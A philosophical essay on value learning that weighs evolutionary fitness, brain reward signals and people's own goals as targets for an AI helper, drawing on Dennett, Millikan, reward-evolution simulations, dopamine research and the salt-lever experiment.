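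Dennett (1983), in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology*, defended the Panglossians. He was using the intentional stance to study the calls of vervet monkeys, and he recognized that its main assumption is also that of adaptationism. Researchers using either approach start by assuming that the thing under study is well designed, and look for another explanation before giving up that assumption. We do the same when a friend does something that makes no sense. We first suppose that she hasn't heard the news or wants something we didn't know about, and only later that she is being irrational. Dennett compared Gould and Lewontin's arguments to those of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who objected to explaining behavior by mental states. Dennett thought that such arguments show the dangers of careless work but are not a fundamental objection to the method.

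That is a fair defense of careful biologists, who can test an explanation of a trait's function by comparing species or altering the trait. It helps a value learner less, which might have only a record of one couple's dinners.

Part of the quarrel came from running separate claims together. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, distinguishes three, none of which implies another:

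- Empirical adaptationism is the claim that selection is so powerful, and so little constrained, that one can largely predict and explain the results of evolution from selection alone. If this is true, almost any human trait one picks will have been shaped for something.
- Explanatory adaptationism is the claim that apparent design is the central problem of biology and that only selection solves it. This could be true even if selection explained just 1% of genetic change at the molecular level, as long as that 1% included eyes. It therefore supports reading a purpose off a human trait only after someone has shown that the trait looks designed.
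- Methodological adaptationism is advice to biologists to approach organisms by looking for good design. It is a reason to ask what jealousy is for, but no reason to believe the first plausible answer, or even that there is an answer.

Only empirical adaptationism would let a machine assign evolved purposes to human traits wholesale, but Gould and Lewontin's criticisms damage this kind most. Godfrey-Smith thinks that Dennett and Dawkins mainly hold the explanatory kind, though they sometimes write as if selection had shaped nearly everything. In *Evolutionary Psychology, Adaptation and Design*, Downes (2015) also places evolutionary psychologists closest to the explanatory kind, and argues that this makes their adaptationism a poor way to organize research on human behavior.

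A well-known series of experiments illustrates the difficulty. Subjects see four cards and a rule, "if p, then q", and must say which cards to turn over to test the rule. Most do badly when the cards show only letters. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be over eighteen, and correctly choose the cards for the person who is drinking and the person who is too young. The psychologist Leda Cosmides concluded that people have an evolved mechanism for catching cheats, meaning those who take a benefit without meeting the condition for it. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak instead attributed the improvement to general rules about permission that people learn from experience.

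Lloyd (1999), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, argues that the experiments do not decide between these explanations, and that Cosmides used evolutionary theory to favor her own. Cosmides could treat many permission rules as exchanges in which meeting the condition is the cost. But Lloyd points out that some conditions cost nothing, such as having to be HIV-negative to donate blood. If Cosmides is right, this kind of reasoning evolved to catch cheats, whereas if Cheng and Holyoak are right, selection may have favored only a general ability to learn, and skill with drinking rules would have no evolved purpose of its own. Lloyd also objects to casting Williams as an opponent of Gould and Lewontin, since all three demanded strong evidence before anyone called a trait an adaptation.

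### The robot and the sleeper

Dennett's 1987 argument begins with a vending machine that accepts American quarters. If it accepts a metal slug, that is a mistake, but nothing inside the machine makes it one. The mechanism responds to properties such as weight and diameter. It counts as a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-slug detector only because its makers and owners want quarters.

Now suppose somebody ships the machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panamanian quarter-balboas from the same stock as American quarters, so the machine accepts both. If a Panamanian soft-drink company has chosen the machine to collect quarter-balboas, accepting one is now correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, even though the machine has not changed.

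Most philosophers would agree that the vending machine has only derived intentionality. Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief can be about a lake. A map can also be about a lake, but only because people made it and use it that way, so its intentionality derives from theirs. Original intentionality would not derive from anything else. John Searle and Jerry Fodor held that human minds have the original kind and that machines like this one have only the derived kind.

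Dennett then asks readers to imagine that they want to experience the twenty-fifth century and can get there only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. Something must protect and power the capsule for over 400 years. A fixed installation could not move if someone decided to build a freeway through it, so the sleeper builds a giant robot to carry the capsule. Because the sleeper will be unconscious, the robot has to find energy, recognize danger and make plans on its own. It may meet other robots with similar missions, so it must also be able to judge when to compete and when to form alliances. It will set itself further goals, some of which may take a century, and be able to report on its own states.

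The argument then goes as follows:

1. The robot gets its aims from the sleeper, who built it to keep the capsule safe until 2401.
2. If no artifact can have original intentionality, the robot's aims remain derived, however clever and independent it becomes.
3. Human bodies are "survival machines", as Dawkins calls them. Natural selection designed them, and the genes inside them are the main beneficiaries.
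4. So people stand to their genes as the robot stands to the sleeper, and human purposes are derived too.

This leaves Searle and Fodor with a difficult choice between admitting that a robot could have aims in the same sense that people do and accepting that human aims are as derived as the robot's. Dennett readily accepts that human intentionality is derived. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls being "dumfounded" that philosophers dismissed this suggestion from "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", since he considered the biology behind it uncontroversial.

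### Where the comparison is weak

The philosopher Fred Dretske doubted that the robot's aims would stay derived. He thought a machine could acquire original intentionality by learning, because its experience would give its internal states functions that no engineer had assigned. Dennett replied, following Fodor, that any line between when a state is acquiring its meaning and when it has that meaning would be arbitrary. He added that natural selection is also trial and error, so if learning can give meaning to learned states, selection can give it to inherited ones. But if trial and error creates purposes wherever it happens, then a person's own learning also creates some, and genes are not the only source of purposes.

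The step from robots to people has a different weakness. The sleeper both designed the robot and is protected by it, but nothing in evolution has both roles. Genes benefit from the design, but Dennett himself says that they "could not be more stupid" and do none of the designing. Natural selection does the designing, but it has no foresight and gains nothing from the result.

Dennett (2009) argues in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* that design doesn't require a mind. A critic complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, one could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it, and Dennett thinks the critic understood Darwin correctly. Selection favored hearts because they pump blood, so there was a reason for hearts long before anyone could state it. Likewise, a newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest without knowing the reason, which is that the other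 chicks would compete with it for its foster parents' attention.

The cuckoo's behavior, like the migration of Mayr's warbler, makes sense even if the bird has no matching goal, and that is enough for biology. But Dennett wants to derive human purposes from earlier ones, as the robot's purposes derive from the sleeper's. For that, natural selection must also have something like a purpose to pass on, and whether it does is a separate dispute.

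Searle and Fodor would reject the conclusion anyway, because they think what a person means is a plain fact. Suppose Jones sees an animal on another planet that only a trained biologist could tell from a horse. On their view, he either mistakenly believes it is a horse or has some other definite belief, whether or not an observer can find out which. Dennett thinks there may be no such fact. He says that when two interpretations of a thing's function are equally well supported, nothing further settles which is right, and that the same is true of what a thought means.

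Searle and Fodor's view is strongly intuitive, because people seem to know directly what they mean when they ask for coffee. Dennett answers that if natural selection built human minds, nothing guarantees people special authority about what they mean. But his answer doesn't support the claim that people are *really* pursuing fitness, because if he is right, neither the person nor a biologist has the final say on what that person is pursuing.

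### Millikan on functions and desires

Ruth Millikan also traces purposes to selection, but she gets more definite answers. In her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, a thing's proper function is roughly whatever earlier versions of it did that explains why new ones keep appearing. Suppose someone tosses a lead pellet at a frog, and the frog swallows it. The frog has made a mistake if the signal from its eye means "fly", but not if it means "small dark moving thing". On Millikan's account the signal means "fly", because earlier frogs got food by responding to it when there was a fly, not from dark specks as such.

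The frogs' evolutionary history doesn't support reading the signal as "something that will help copy my genes", even though catching flies helped the frogs only because it helped copy their genes. Every adaptation did that, so if the signal meant nothing more, it would mean the same as every other signal in the frog that evolved to guide behavior. To say what a mechanism is for, one has to name its particular contribution.

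Millikan's account also allows for new purposes. A chameleon's skin has a mechanism whose function is to match whatever the animal is sitting on. If the surface is one that no chameleon has ever touched, the skin may take on a pattern that has never existed before, but the pattern still has the function of matching that surface. Similarly, the human capacity to form desires has a long history of selection, but it can produce a desire that no ancestor had, and the function of that desire is to bring about what is desired. So the couple's wish not to have a child this year has a function, which the contraceptive pills help to fulfill, even though the capacity behind the wish evolved because it led to descendants.

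### When the robot and the sleeper want different things

Dennett expects that the robot may turn against the sleeper's purposes, perhaps because another robot has persuaded it to give up its mission for some other cause. Similarly, he says that preserving genes is the original reason people exist, but that they can learn to ignore it and decide for themselves what matters most.

Suppose that by 2250 the robot has spent sixty years in a valley with several others and wants to finish a dam that will protect them from floods. The sleeper has a 70% chance of surviving until 2401 if the robot stays, and a 95% chance if it leaves for the desert. The robot knows both figures and stays. A value learner that took the sleeper's purpose as the robot's would treat staying as an error and try to get the robot to leave, while one that took the robot's goals at face value would help with the dam.

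The robot can care about its neighbors because the sleeper gave it the ability to form alliances. But this history is a poor guide to what the robot will do next. It will look for stone, repair cracks and turn down offers of a lift to the desert, which all makes sense if it wants the dam. Someone could still claim that it wants to protect the sleeper and is planning badly, but it is hard to say what its mistake would be, since it has the relevant facts and has thought about them.

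A goal is also generally no less a person's own because someone else instilled it for their own purposes. Parents might teach their daughter the piano because they want an accompanist for their singing. If she still plays at forty because she loves it, that love is hers. The origin of a goal does seem to matter in some cases, as when a cult drills a new member into wanting to give away her savings. But the cult overrode things she already wanted and made it hard for her to reconsider. The sleeper did not override any earlier wishes of the robot's, because there was no robot beforehand, and natural selection did not override any earlier wishes of the couple's.

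A goal could still be less than fully the robot's own if the sleeper had left the robot unable to change it. For example, the robot might have to walk back to a charging station every night, however pointless it finds the trip. Some human cravings are like that, and people often disown them. The couple's decision about children is different, because they can give reasons for it and may change their minds. The psychologist Keith Stanovich goes further and urges people to pursue their own goals when those conflict with spreading their genes.

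Dennett's vending machine got a new function in Panama because somebody there chose it for a new job. The couple have similarly put an inherited appetite to a new use, being close to each other. So even by the rule Dennett applies to the machine, sex without conception is no more a mistake for them than accepting a quarter-balboa is for the machine in Panama.

The one good reason to side with the sleeper is that the sleeper is a person who will die if the capsule fails. A passing helper might rightly move the capsule to the desert, whatever the robot's goals were. But this reason has nothing to do with where those goals came from. If the capsule held only a steel plate with text on it, and the robot's mission was to have the text copied as often as possible, the helper would have no such reason to interfere with the dam. Genes are much more like the plate than the sleeper, because things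 can go well or badly for them only in the sense that they do or don't get copied.

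## The case for the brain's reward signals

The brain's reward signals seem better for a helper to serve than inclusive fitness, because a thirsty person benefits a lot from a drink, while a gene gains nothing from being copied. The signals also arrive within seconds, whereas fitness depends on descendants whom a person may never meet. That delay explains why animals have reward signals.

### Why selection builds a reward that is not fitness

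An animal cannot use its fitness to learn which berries to eat, because the result comes in too late, often after the animal has died. It needs a signal that follows soon after the action. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which signal would serve selection best. They start with a learning agent, a set of reward functions that it could inherit, and a range of environments in which it might live. For each reward function r, the agent lives out a life in which it learns to collect as much r as it can. A separate fitness function F then scores its whole history, h. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average score:

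r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)]

The agent learns only from the reward, r, and never observes fitness, F. One might expect the best r to be a copy of F, which would reward agents for exactly what counts toward fitness.

Singh and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid of 6 × 6 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differ from one life to the next, so each agent has to find the food and water. Whenever the agent eats, it stops being hungry for one step and gains one point of fitness. Drinking earns no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and an agent that has drunk becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step.

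The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gives a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. The agents lived for 75,000 steps. The winning reward function was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Many reward functions led to more eating than the best one that ignored thirst, and all of them penalized thirst. The bottom row of the table, which gives the rewards when agents weren't hungry, made little difference because agents were hungry nearly all the time. The top row mattered a great deal. Its penalty for thirst is −0.01 − (−0.05) = 0.04, and fitness peaked at that value and fell quickly when the penalty was larger or smaller.

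Rough arithmetic suggests why. A drink keeps thirst away for about ten steps, so it spares the agent about 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 in penalties, while a meal improves its reward by 0.5 − (−0.01) = 0.51. Even an agent that has never found the food therefore has a good reason to go to the water, and drinking leaves it able to eat when it does find the food. If the penalty were ten times larger, a drink would be worth about eight meals, and the agent would tend to stay by the water. Singh and colleagues found reward functions that kept agents free of thirst much more of the time, but those agents ate too little.

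Someone watching a successful agent walk back and forth can't yet tell whether it wants water for its own sake or drinks only so that it can eat. The programmers know that it gets reward directly for water, even though water contributes to fitness only by making eating possible.

Singh and colleagues then replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contained food, which escaped one step after the agent opened the box, so the agent had to eat at once. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, and nothing the agent did during that time could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when one box was half open and −0.05 the rest of the time. Hungry agents therefore got the most reward by opening boxes, and they spent the first half of their lives learning to open empty ones. When the food appeared,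 they were ready to eat it at nearly their full rate, while agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that boxes were worth opening.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues conclude in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that exploration is itself a primary reward, as sweetness is. Under some conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to explore. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children start exploring so soon after birth that they can hardly have learned that it leads to food. If Singh and colleagues are right, reading behavior as the pursuit of brain reward doesn't reduce it to the pursuit of food and sex and the avoidance of pain.

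### Rewards that evolve through births and deaths

Singh and colleagues searched through every reward function on their lists and picked the best, which natural selection cannot do. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) let births and deaths determine which rewards were passed on. Their agents move around a simulated enclosure, gaining energy from food and losing it by moving. Agents with more energy are less likely to die and more likely to have a child. The child inherits its parent's rewards for eating and physical effort, with random changes to both, but nothing its parent learned.

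All these rewards started close to zero. After 300 to 400 generations, the reward for eating was positive in almost every agent in all five runs. The reward for effort became slightly negative in three runs, as expected if effort wastes energy, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a reward for moving helps newborns, who have to explore before they have found any food, even though it makes experienced foragers inefficient. When the researchers made the enclosure smaller and food easy to find, the rewards hardly evolved.

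Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added predators and let the prey inherit rewards for seeing a predator and for seeing one another. Fear, meaning a negative reward for seeing a predator, often evolved. But in two of the five main runs, most of the prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators, along with a strongly positive one for seeing other prey. Their strong attraction to other prey may have protected them well enough that they didn't need fear. In another run, a lineage that gathered in groups lived alongside one whose members scattered and turned away from predators. Fear of stationary pits did not evolve, although falling into one took away as much energy as ten pieces of food provide.

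The same rules for survival and reproduction thus produced opposite rewards. Even someone who knew everything about these animals' fitness would have to examine a particular animal to learn whether it gets positive or negative reward from seeing a predator. That is a reason to treat reward as a separate level rather than a rough copy of fitness. The result also means that members of one population can inherit quite different rewards, which is a problem for anyone hoping to find a single set that all people share.

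### Dopamine and prediction errors

To find out what a real animal gets reward from, researchers have to look in its brain. The most famous evidence concerns dopamine, and it makes sense only in light of how a learning agent updates its estimates. The agents of Singh and colleagues keep an estimate, Q, of the future reward to expect after each action in each situation. After every step, they correct it:

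new Q = old Q + α[r + γ(best Q in the new situation) − old Q]

Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor and α sets how fast the agent learns. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, which measures how much better or worse things have turned out than the agent expected. The same idea works for a value function. If the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, the error is:

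δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in *Science* that certain dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Schultz had recorded from such neurons in monkeys that learned to expect fruit juice after a cue.

Suppose a light is followed by juice worth 1, and γ is 0.9. At first the light has a value of 0, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After many trials the light's value has risen to 1, and the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The light is still unexpected, so it now produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. If no juice follows the light, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The neurons behaved much like this. They fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly. After training, they fired at the cue instead of the juice, and paused if the juice failed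 to arrive on time.

The match is impressive because computer scientists had developed the formula for training machines. It suggests that the brain contains something like a reward function and a value function. But it also shows that dopamine would be a poor target for a value learner, because dopamine signals prediction errors, and reward is only one term in the error. By the hundredth trial, the neurons have stopped responding to the juice, although it is as sweet as it was on the first. A machine that tried to give the couple as many dopamine bursts as possible would serve lemon tart on random evenings, so that they could never predict it. It might also encourage them to expect bad dinners, since lower expectations produce larger errors. Anyone who wants to serve brain reward needs to find r, the reward term in the error.

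### Reward as the restoring of balance

One proposal is that r measures how far an event brings the body back into balance. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe the body's state H as a list of quantities such as temperature and blood sugar, each with an ideal level, or setpoint. They define drive as the distance between the body's state and its setpoints:

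D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of the i-th quantity and hᵢ* is its setpoint, while n and m control how quickly drive grows with distance. If an event changes the body's state by K, its reward is the amount by which it reduces drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With n = 4, m = 2 and water as the only quantity, drive is the square of the shortfall. Someone who is three glasses short has a drive of 9. The first glass lowers it to 4, for a reward of 5. The second glass brings a reward of 3 and the third brings 1, while a fourth would bring −1 because it overshoots the target. So a glass of water can be very rewarding, slightly rewarding or unpleasant, depending on how much the person has already drunk.

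Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that collects as much of this reward as possible, with later rewards discounted, will keep its body as close to balance as possible. The proof is short if time runs in steps. Each reward is the drop from one drive to the next, and adding up the discounted drops gives:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, the drive it starts with, so it can increase the left-hand side only by lowering its later drives. The sooner it lowers them, the larger the increase. Without discounting, the sum would depend only on the body's starting and final states, and an animal would have no reason to avoid a dangerous fever as long as it recovered.

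This account also covers behavior that comes before any need arises. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a daily cue followed by alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days the animals learned to warm up at the cue, and the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal.

*eLife* published the paper along with comments from its editors and reviewers. One objection was that people overeat and take drugs, which hardly looks like restoring balance. A reviewer added that Keramati and Gutkin had assumed their main conclusion by defining drive as they did. The reviewer is right in that the proof shows what follows if the brain computes reward this way, but not whether it does. The monkeys at the window are another difficulty, because it is hard to name the bodily quantity that a view restores.

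Keramati and Gutkin reply that people overeat because the brain can overestimate how much a very tasty food helps. It can't wait for digestion to show the benefit, so it relies on taste. A value learner would still need to know whether r is the brain's estimate or the balance that the brain is trying to estimate. If r is the estimate, the machine should bring the couple more tart even when they are full, but if r is the balance, it should take the tart away.

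### The salt experiment

The strongest evidence that inherited circuits can determine what an animal pursues, even against everything it has learned, comes from an experiment on rats. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that whenever a certain metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, a tube would squirt water three times as salty as the sea into their mouths. The rats found the water disgusting and learned to turn away from the lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled a second lever, which came before sugar water, and mostly ignored a third, which predicted nothing.

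After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state the rats had never been in before. In the next test, the salt lever came out without any salt water. The first time it appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and gnawed it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. They did not become more interested in the other levers. When their sodium levels returned to normal, much of the attraction disappeared.

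A value function learned only from past rewards can't explain this. Every experience with the salt lever had been bad, so its learned value was negative. The rats had not tasted the salt water since the injection, so no prediction error had corrected that value. They should have avoided the lever until they tasted the water and found that they now liked it. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recomputes desire when the animal meets a cue, by combining what it has learned about the cue with the body's present state. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* had already expressed this idea as a formula in which a bodily state can change a cue's value at that moment. The result doesn't refute the account of the monkeys and the juice, but it shows that learning from errors is only part of how brains assign value.

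Dopamine neurons' response to salt depends on need. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, their activity fell below its usual level when well-fed rats tasted salt. After the rats had lost sodium, the same taste produced higher peaks of activity than sugar had.

A value learner that had observed only the first part of Robinson and Berridge's experiment would have inferred that the rats hate the salt lever. If it were designed to help them, it would have removed the lever, so the rats would not have had it when they sought it after the injection. A value learner with the inherited rule, roughly "salt is good when sodium is low", would have left the lever in place. Russell argued that a reward function carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does. In this experiment, an inherited reward function also carries over better than a learned value function.

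The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains the result in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts with no knowledge of the world, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits the genome specifies. The rats' learning subsystem predicted the taste of salt whenever the lever came out, both before and after the injection, but the steering subsystem responded differently to that prediction once sodium was low.

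Byrnes contrasts this with an experiment in which Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had already drunk the sugar water while thirsty preferred the lever. Byrnes suggests that the steering subsystem gets a useful prediction only when the outcome is seconds away. The salt lever came out eight seconds before the squirt, whereas the thirsty rats would have had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap.

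Something similar happened to Dickinson on holiday in Sicily. One afternoon he ate a watermelon, and that evening he drank too much wine and threw up. The next morning he was thirsty and set out to find another watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put the fruit in his mouth. At breakfast, a machine that served his brain's reward would have advised him not to go, whereas one that served his goal at the time would have directed him to the market.

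### Physical, inherited and shared

The watermelon example shows one reason to target the brain's reward signals. Because the circuits are physical, a machine might predict what will reward a person before the person knows. Behavior alone fits any reward function, given a suitable planner, but someone who can see how a circuit responds to salt doesn't have to guess from what the animal does.

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, use recent maps of all the cells in the mouse brain to support Byrnes's division. The cortex has far more neurons than the hypothalamus or brainstem, but these deeper regions have the greatest variety of neuron types. They argue that this is because learning needs many copies of a few general-purpose circuits, while each innate drive needs its own specialized circuits. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells in the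 steering subsystem can produce thirst, itching, nausea or even the experience of being alone. Doctors who stimulated these regions in human patients have reported despair, shame and extreme generosity. The variety of cells is weaker evidence about reward than these stimulation results, because many of the specialized circuits run things like swallowing, which requires precise control of dozens of muscles but isn't something people pursue.

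Because the brain's reward circuits are inherited, they give a value learner some protection against manipulation. A cult can teach a new member to want to give away her savings, but it can't so easily train her hypothalamus to respond to exhaustion and loneliness as good. If the value learner found that she was sleeping four hours a night and missing her sister, it would have some reason to doubt that the cult was good for her, even if she said it was.

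Byrnes says that inherited rewards also include social ones. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he writes that the brain's reward function covers dozens of things besides pain and eating when hungry, and he discusses "Sympathy Reward", which makes other people's happiness or suffering matter to us. *Social drives 2* (2025) adds "Approval Reward", a drive to be someone whom others think well of. In that post's discussion, a reader objects that a wish for approval can keep people enforcing a norm but can't explain how they started enforcing it, especially a harmless one such as a rule about clothes. Byrnes accepts that something else may have to start the process.

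A hardwired circuit would also need some way to recognize social events. Nobody is born knowing what counts as an insult, so the genome can't contain a list of insults to feel bad about. Byrnes sketches an answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). Simple inherited visual rules can pick out certain sights, and the brainstem can direct attention to them and speed up learning. The amygdala can then learn which patterns of brain activity tend to come before an innate reaction, so an inherited reaction could become attached to ideas that no ancestor ever had. If that is right, the couple's wish to be close to each other may be as firmly rooted in inherited reward as their taste for sugar.

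Byrnes wants to understand these rewards partly because they might help people build AI with better motives, but he doesn't propose that a machine should maximize them. Sympathy Reward shows the problem with maximizing them. A person who feels bad whenever they think about a sick friend can get rid of the feeling by helping the friend or, with less effort, by forgetting about them.

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, give inherited rewards a more modest role, as a value learner's prior, or what it assumes before seeing any evidence. They suggest that human values combine values shared by all mammals with human thinking and several thousand years of culture. For the mammalian part, they use seven emotional systems identified by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his coauthor Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. A machine that starts with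 these can learn from fewer examples and so make fewer harmful mistakes. For example, a household robot that already expects mammals to form attachments has a reason to check with the family before cooking their cat, even if it has worked out that the cat is nutritious.

Treating mammalian values as a prior is the most defensible use of the brain-reward level. A prior can be wrong and still be useful, because evidence can correct it, and Sarma and Hay say that mammalian values are not the same as human values. But they lean toward treating the inherited part as more basic. In one of their examples, a person who wants Indian food and a friend who wants Italian turn out to want spices and noodles, so a Thai restaurant suits them both. That works if spices and noodles are all they care about. If the friend wants to go to the Italian restaurant because her aunt has just opened it, a Thai restaurant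 won't satisfy her, and a machine that looked for the simpler desire underneath would miss her reason for going.

### Wanting, liking and a common scale

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argued that the brain's reward has separable parts, whereas the case so far has treated it as one thing. They reviewed the evidence and tested rats that had lost most of their dopamine. They concluded that dopamine makes rewards and the cues for them attractive, a property they call incentive salience, but produces neither the pleasure of a reward nor the learning that follows it. They call the attraction "wanting" and the pleasure "liking". Researchers can measure liking in rats by their faces, because rats stick out their tongues at sugar and gape at bitter tastes.

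Wanting and liking usually go together. In the salt experiment, the rats wanted the lever before they had tasted the salt again, but most soon began making the faces that go with pleasant tastes, and they liked the salt water when it came. But an addict may want a drug more and more while getting less and less pleasure from it. A machine that served the addict's wanting would supply the drug, while one that served the addict's liking would look for something more enjoyable.

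Kanagawa and Doya match liking to the reward function and wanting to the learned policy. On that scheme, a value learner that targets the brain's reward signals should serve liking. But choices mainly reveal wanting, so an observer who watched an addict and assumed they planned well would infer that the drug was very rewarding, even if the addict did not enjoy it. To avoid this mistake, the observer would need separate evidence of pleasure. Even then, pleasure may not be the right thing to serve. Someone who gives up an enjoyable drug to look after their children is not obviously making an error.

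In 2021 the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv questioned whether the brain stores value as a single quantity. Neurons that seem to track an option's value may be tracking something that accompanies it, such as the animal's attention. An animal can also learn what to do in a situation without estimating what each option is worth, just as some learning algorithms improve a policy directly.

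Hayden and Niv's doubts apply more to the value function than to primary reward, since an animal that learns a policy directly still needs a signal of when it has done well. In Byrnes's account, the steering subsystem provides this by combining many drives into a single signal, which he calls valence. But if Hayden and Niv are right, researchers may never find a place in the brain where an evening with friends and a slice of tart have values on the same scale. The designers of a machine that had to choose between the two for someone would then have to supply a scale themselves.

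### Stimulating the circuit directly

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever that sent a brief electric current into their own brains. When the electrode was in certain places, the rats pressed the lever repeatedly. As Singh and colleagues note, animals will work enthusiastically for such stimulation even when they are not deprived of anything. A machine that treated the couple's reward signals as their goal would therefore do best to feed them through tubes and stimulate their brains continuously.

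Most people would call this a disaster, and anyone who thinks people pursue reward has to explain what went wrong. They could answer that the machine treated reward signals as rewards. Schultz uses "rewards" for the objects and events that make an animal come back for more, and "reward signals" for what reward neurons produce in response. If people pursue the events, such as eating something sweet or seeing a friend, then an electrode produces the signal without the reward, much as holding a thermometer over a match raises the reading without the patient having a fever.

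The answer helps, but the machine now needs a rule for which events count. Ripe fruit activates the circuits for sweetness, and so do lemon tart and saccharin. Chen and Macosko say that processed sugar and social media hijack inherited drives, which suggests that they are more like the electrode than the fruit. If the machine counts only the events that the circuits evolved to detect, it can rule out the electrode, but the tart and sex with contraception become doubtful too, and it is again judging the couple's lives by what helped their ancestors. If it counts whatever the couple are glad to have in their lives, it can keep the tart and reject the electrode, but it is then relying on the couple's own goals to decide which rewards are real.

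Another objection is that the couple would refuse the electrode if the machine offered it. They have never felt the current, so their value functions, which are learned estimates of reward, give it little value. The AI safety writer Kaj Sotala holds that a person's values are these estimates and not the reward itself. But a machine that aims at the reward has to treat the refusal as a mistake, because the couple have badly underestimated what the current would do. After one session they would correct their estimate and ask for another, and the machine would treat that request as proof that it had understood them correctly.

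## The case for the person's own goals

A machine that serves the couple's own goals can take their refusal of the electrode at face value. They want to see their friends, look after each other and perhaps have a child one day, and they could do little of that under a steady current. They can know this without having felt the current, so their refusal doesn't depend on underestimating how good it would feel.

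On this view, a value learner should aim at whatever a person has come to care about. Natural selection built the person's brain, and rewards, parents and luck influenced what the person came to care about. This history helps explain why the couple love lemon tart and each other, but it doesn't make the tart a substitute for ripe fruit or the marriage a way to produce a reward signal. To build a value learner, though, someone has to define caring precisely enough for the machine to detect it.

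### Why a ranking of options is not enough

Economists already have a formal account of what people want. Given options A and B, a person prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent between them. If these preferences are consistent enough, a utility function can represent them by giving each option a number. An economist can infer the preferences from choices alone, without considering what goes on inside the person.

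Sotala (2016) argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that a value learner must not ignore a person's own goals. In the "Less Is More" psychological test, children see a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and they get the treats from the tray they *don't* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats and so receive two, even though they understand the rule. A machine that inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude that they wanted fewer treats. A drug addict may want a drug and also want to be rid of that desire, and a ranking that puts the drug first leaves out the second want.

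Rankings also omit how things feel, so they don't distinguish a joyless compulsion from a pleasure. They don't show how a person's preferences will develop, and they give little guidance when the world changes. American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, with no height limit. After airplanes were invented, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld that decision, since otherwise every transcontinental flight would have led to countless trespass suits. Sotala suggests that people accepted the change because landowners lost almost nothing they cared about, while everyone gained a new way to travel. A machine given only people's preference for ownership without a height limit, and not their reasons for it, could not have inferred that they would accept the change.

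### Concepts that carry feeling

Sotala's alternative starts from the difference between reward and value. To learn efficiently which situations lead to reward, a brain must group situations that lead to the same reward, and Sotala suggests that concepts developed partly to do this grouping. He cites an agent that DeepMind trained to play 49 Atari games. In its internal representation of *Space Invaders*, screens with similar value lay close together even when they looked different, while similar-looking screens lay further apart if their values differed.

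He then proposes that human values are concepts abstracted from situations in which a person has been rewarded, and that people come to value these concepts for their own sake. The brain stores at least part of a concept's value as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with it.

Affect behaves much as a value function should. It guides choices. In a survey of American adults, the feelings that people associated with nuclear power helped to predict whether they supported it, independently of their general worldview. Affect also changes with circumstances, as when someone walking alone at night starts to dread a familiar street. And it spreads from an outcome to the events that lead up to it, just as a reinforcement learner passes value back to earlier situations. A woman who is afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about any occasion when someone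 might suggest going there.

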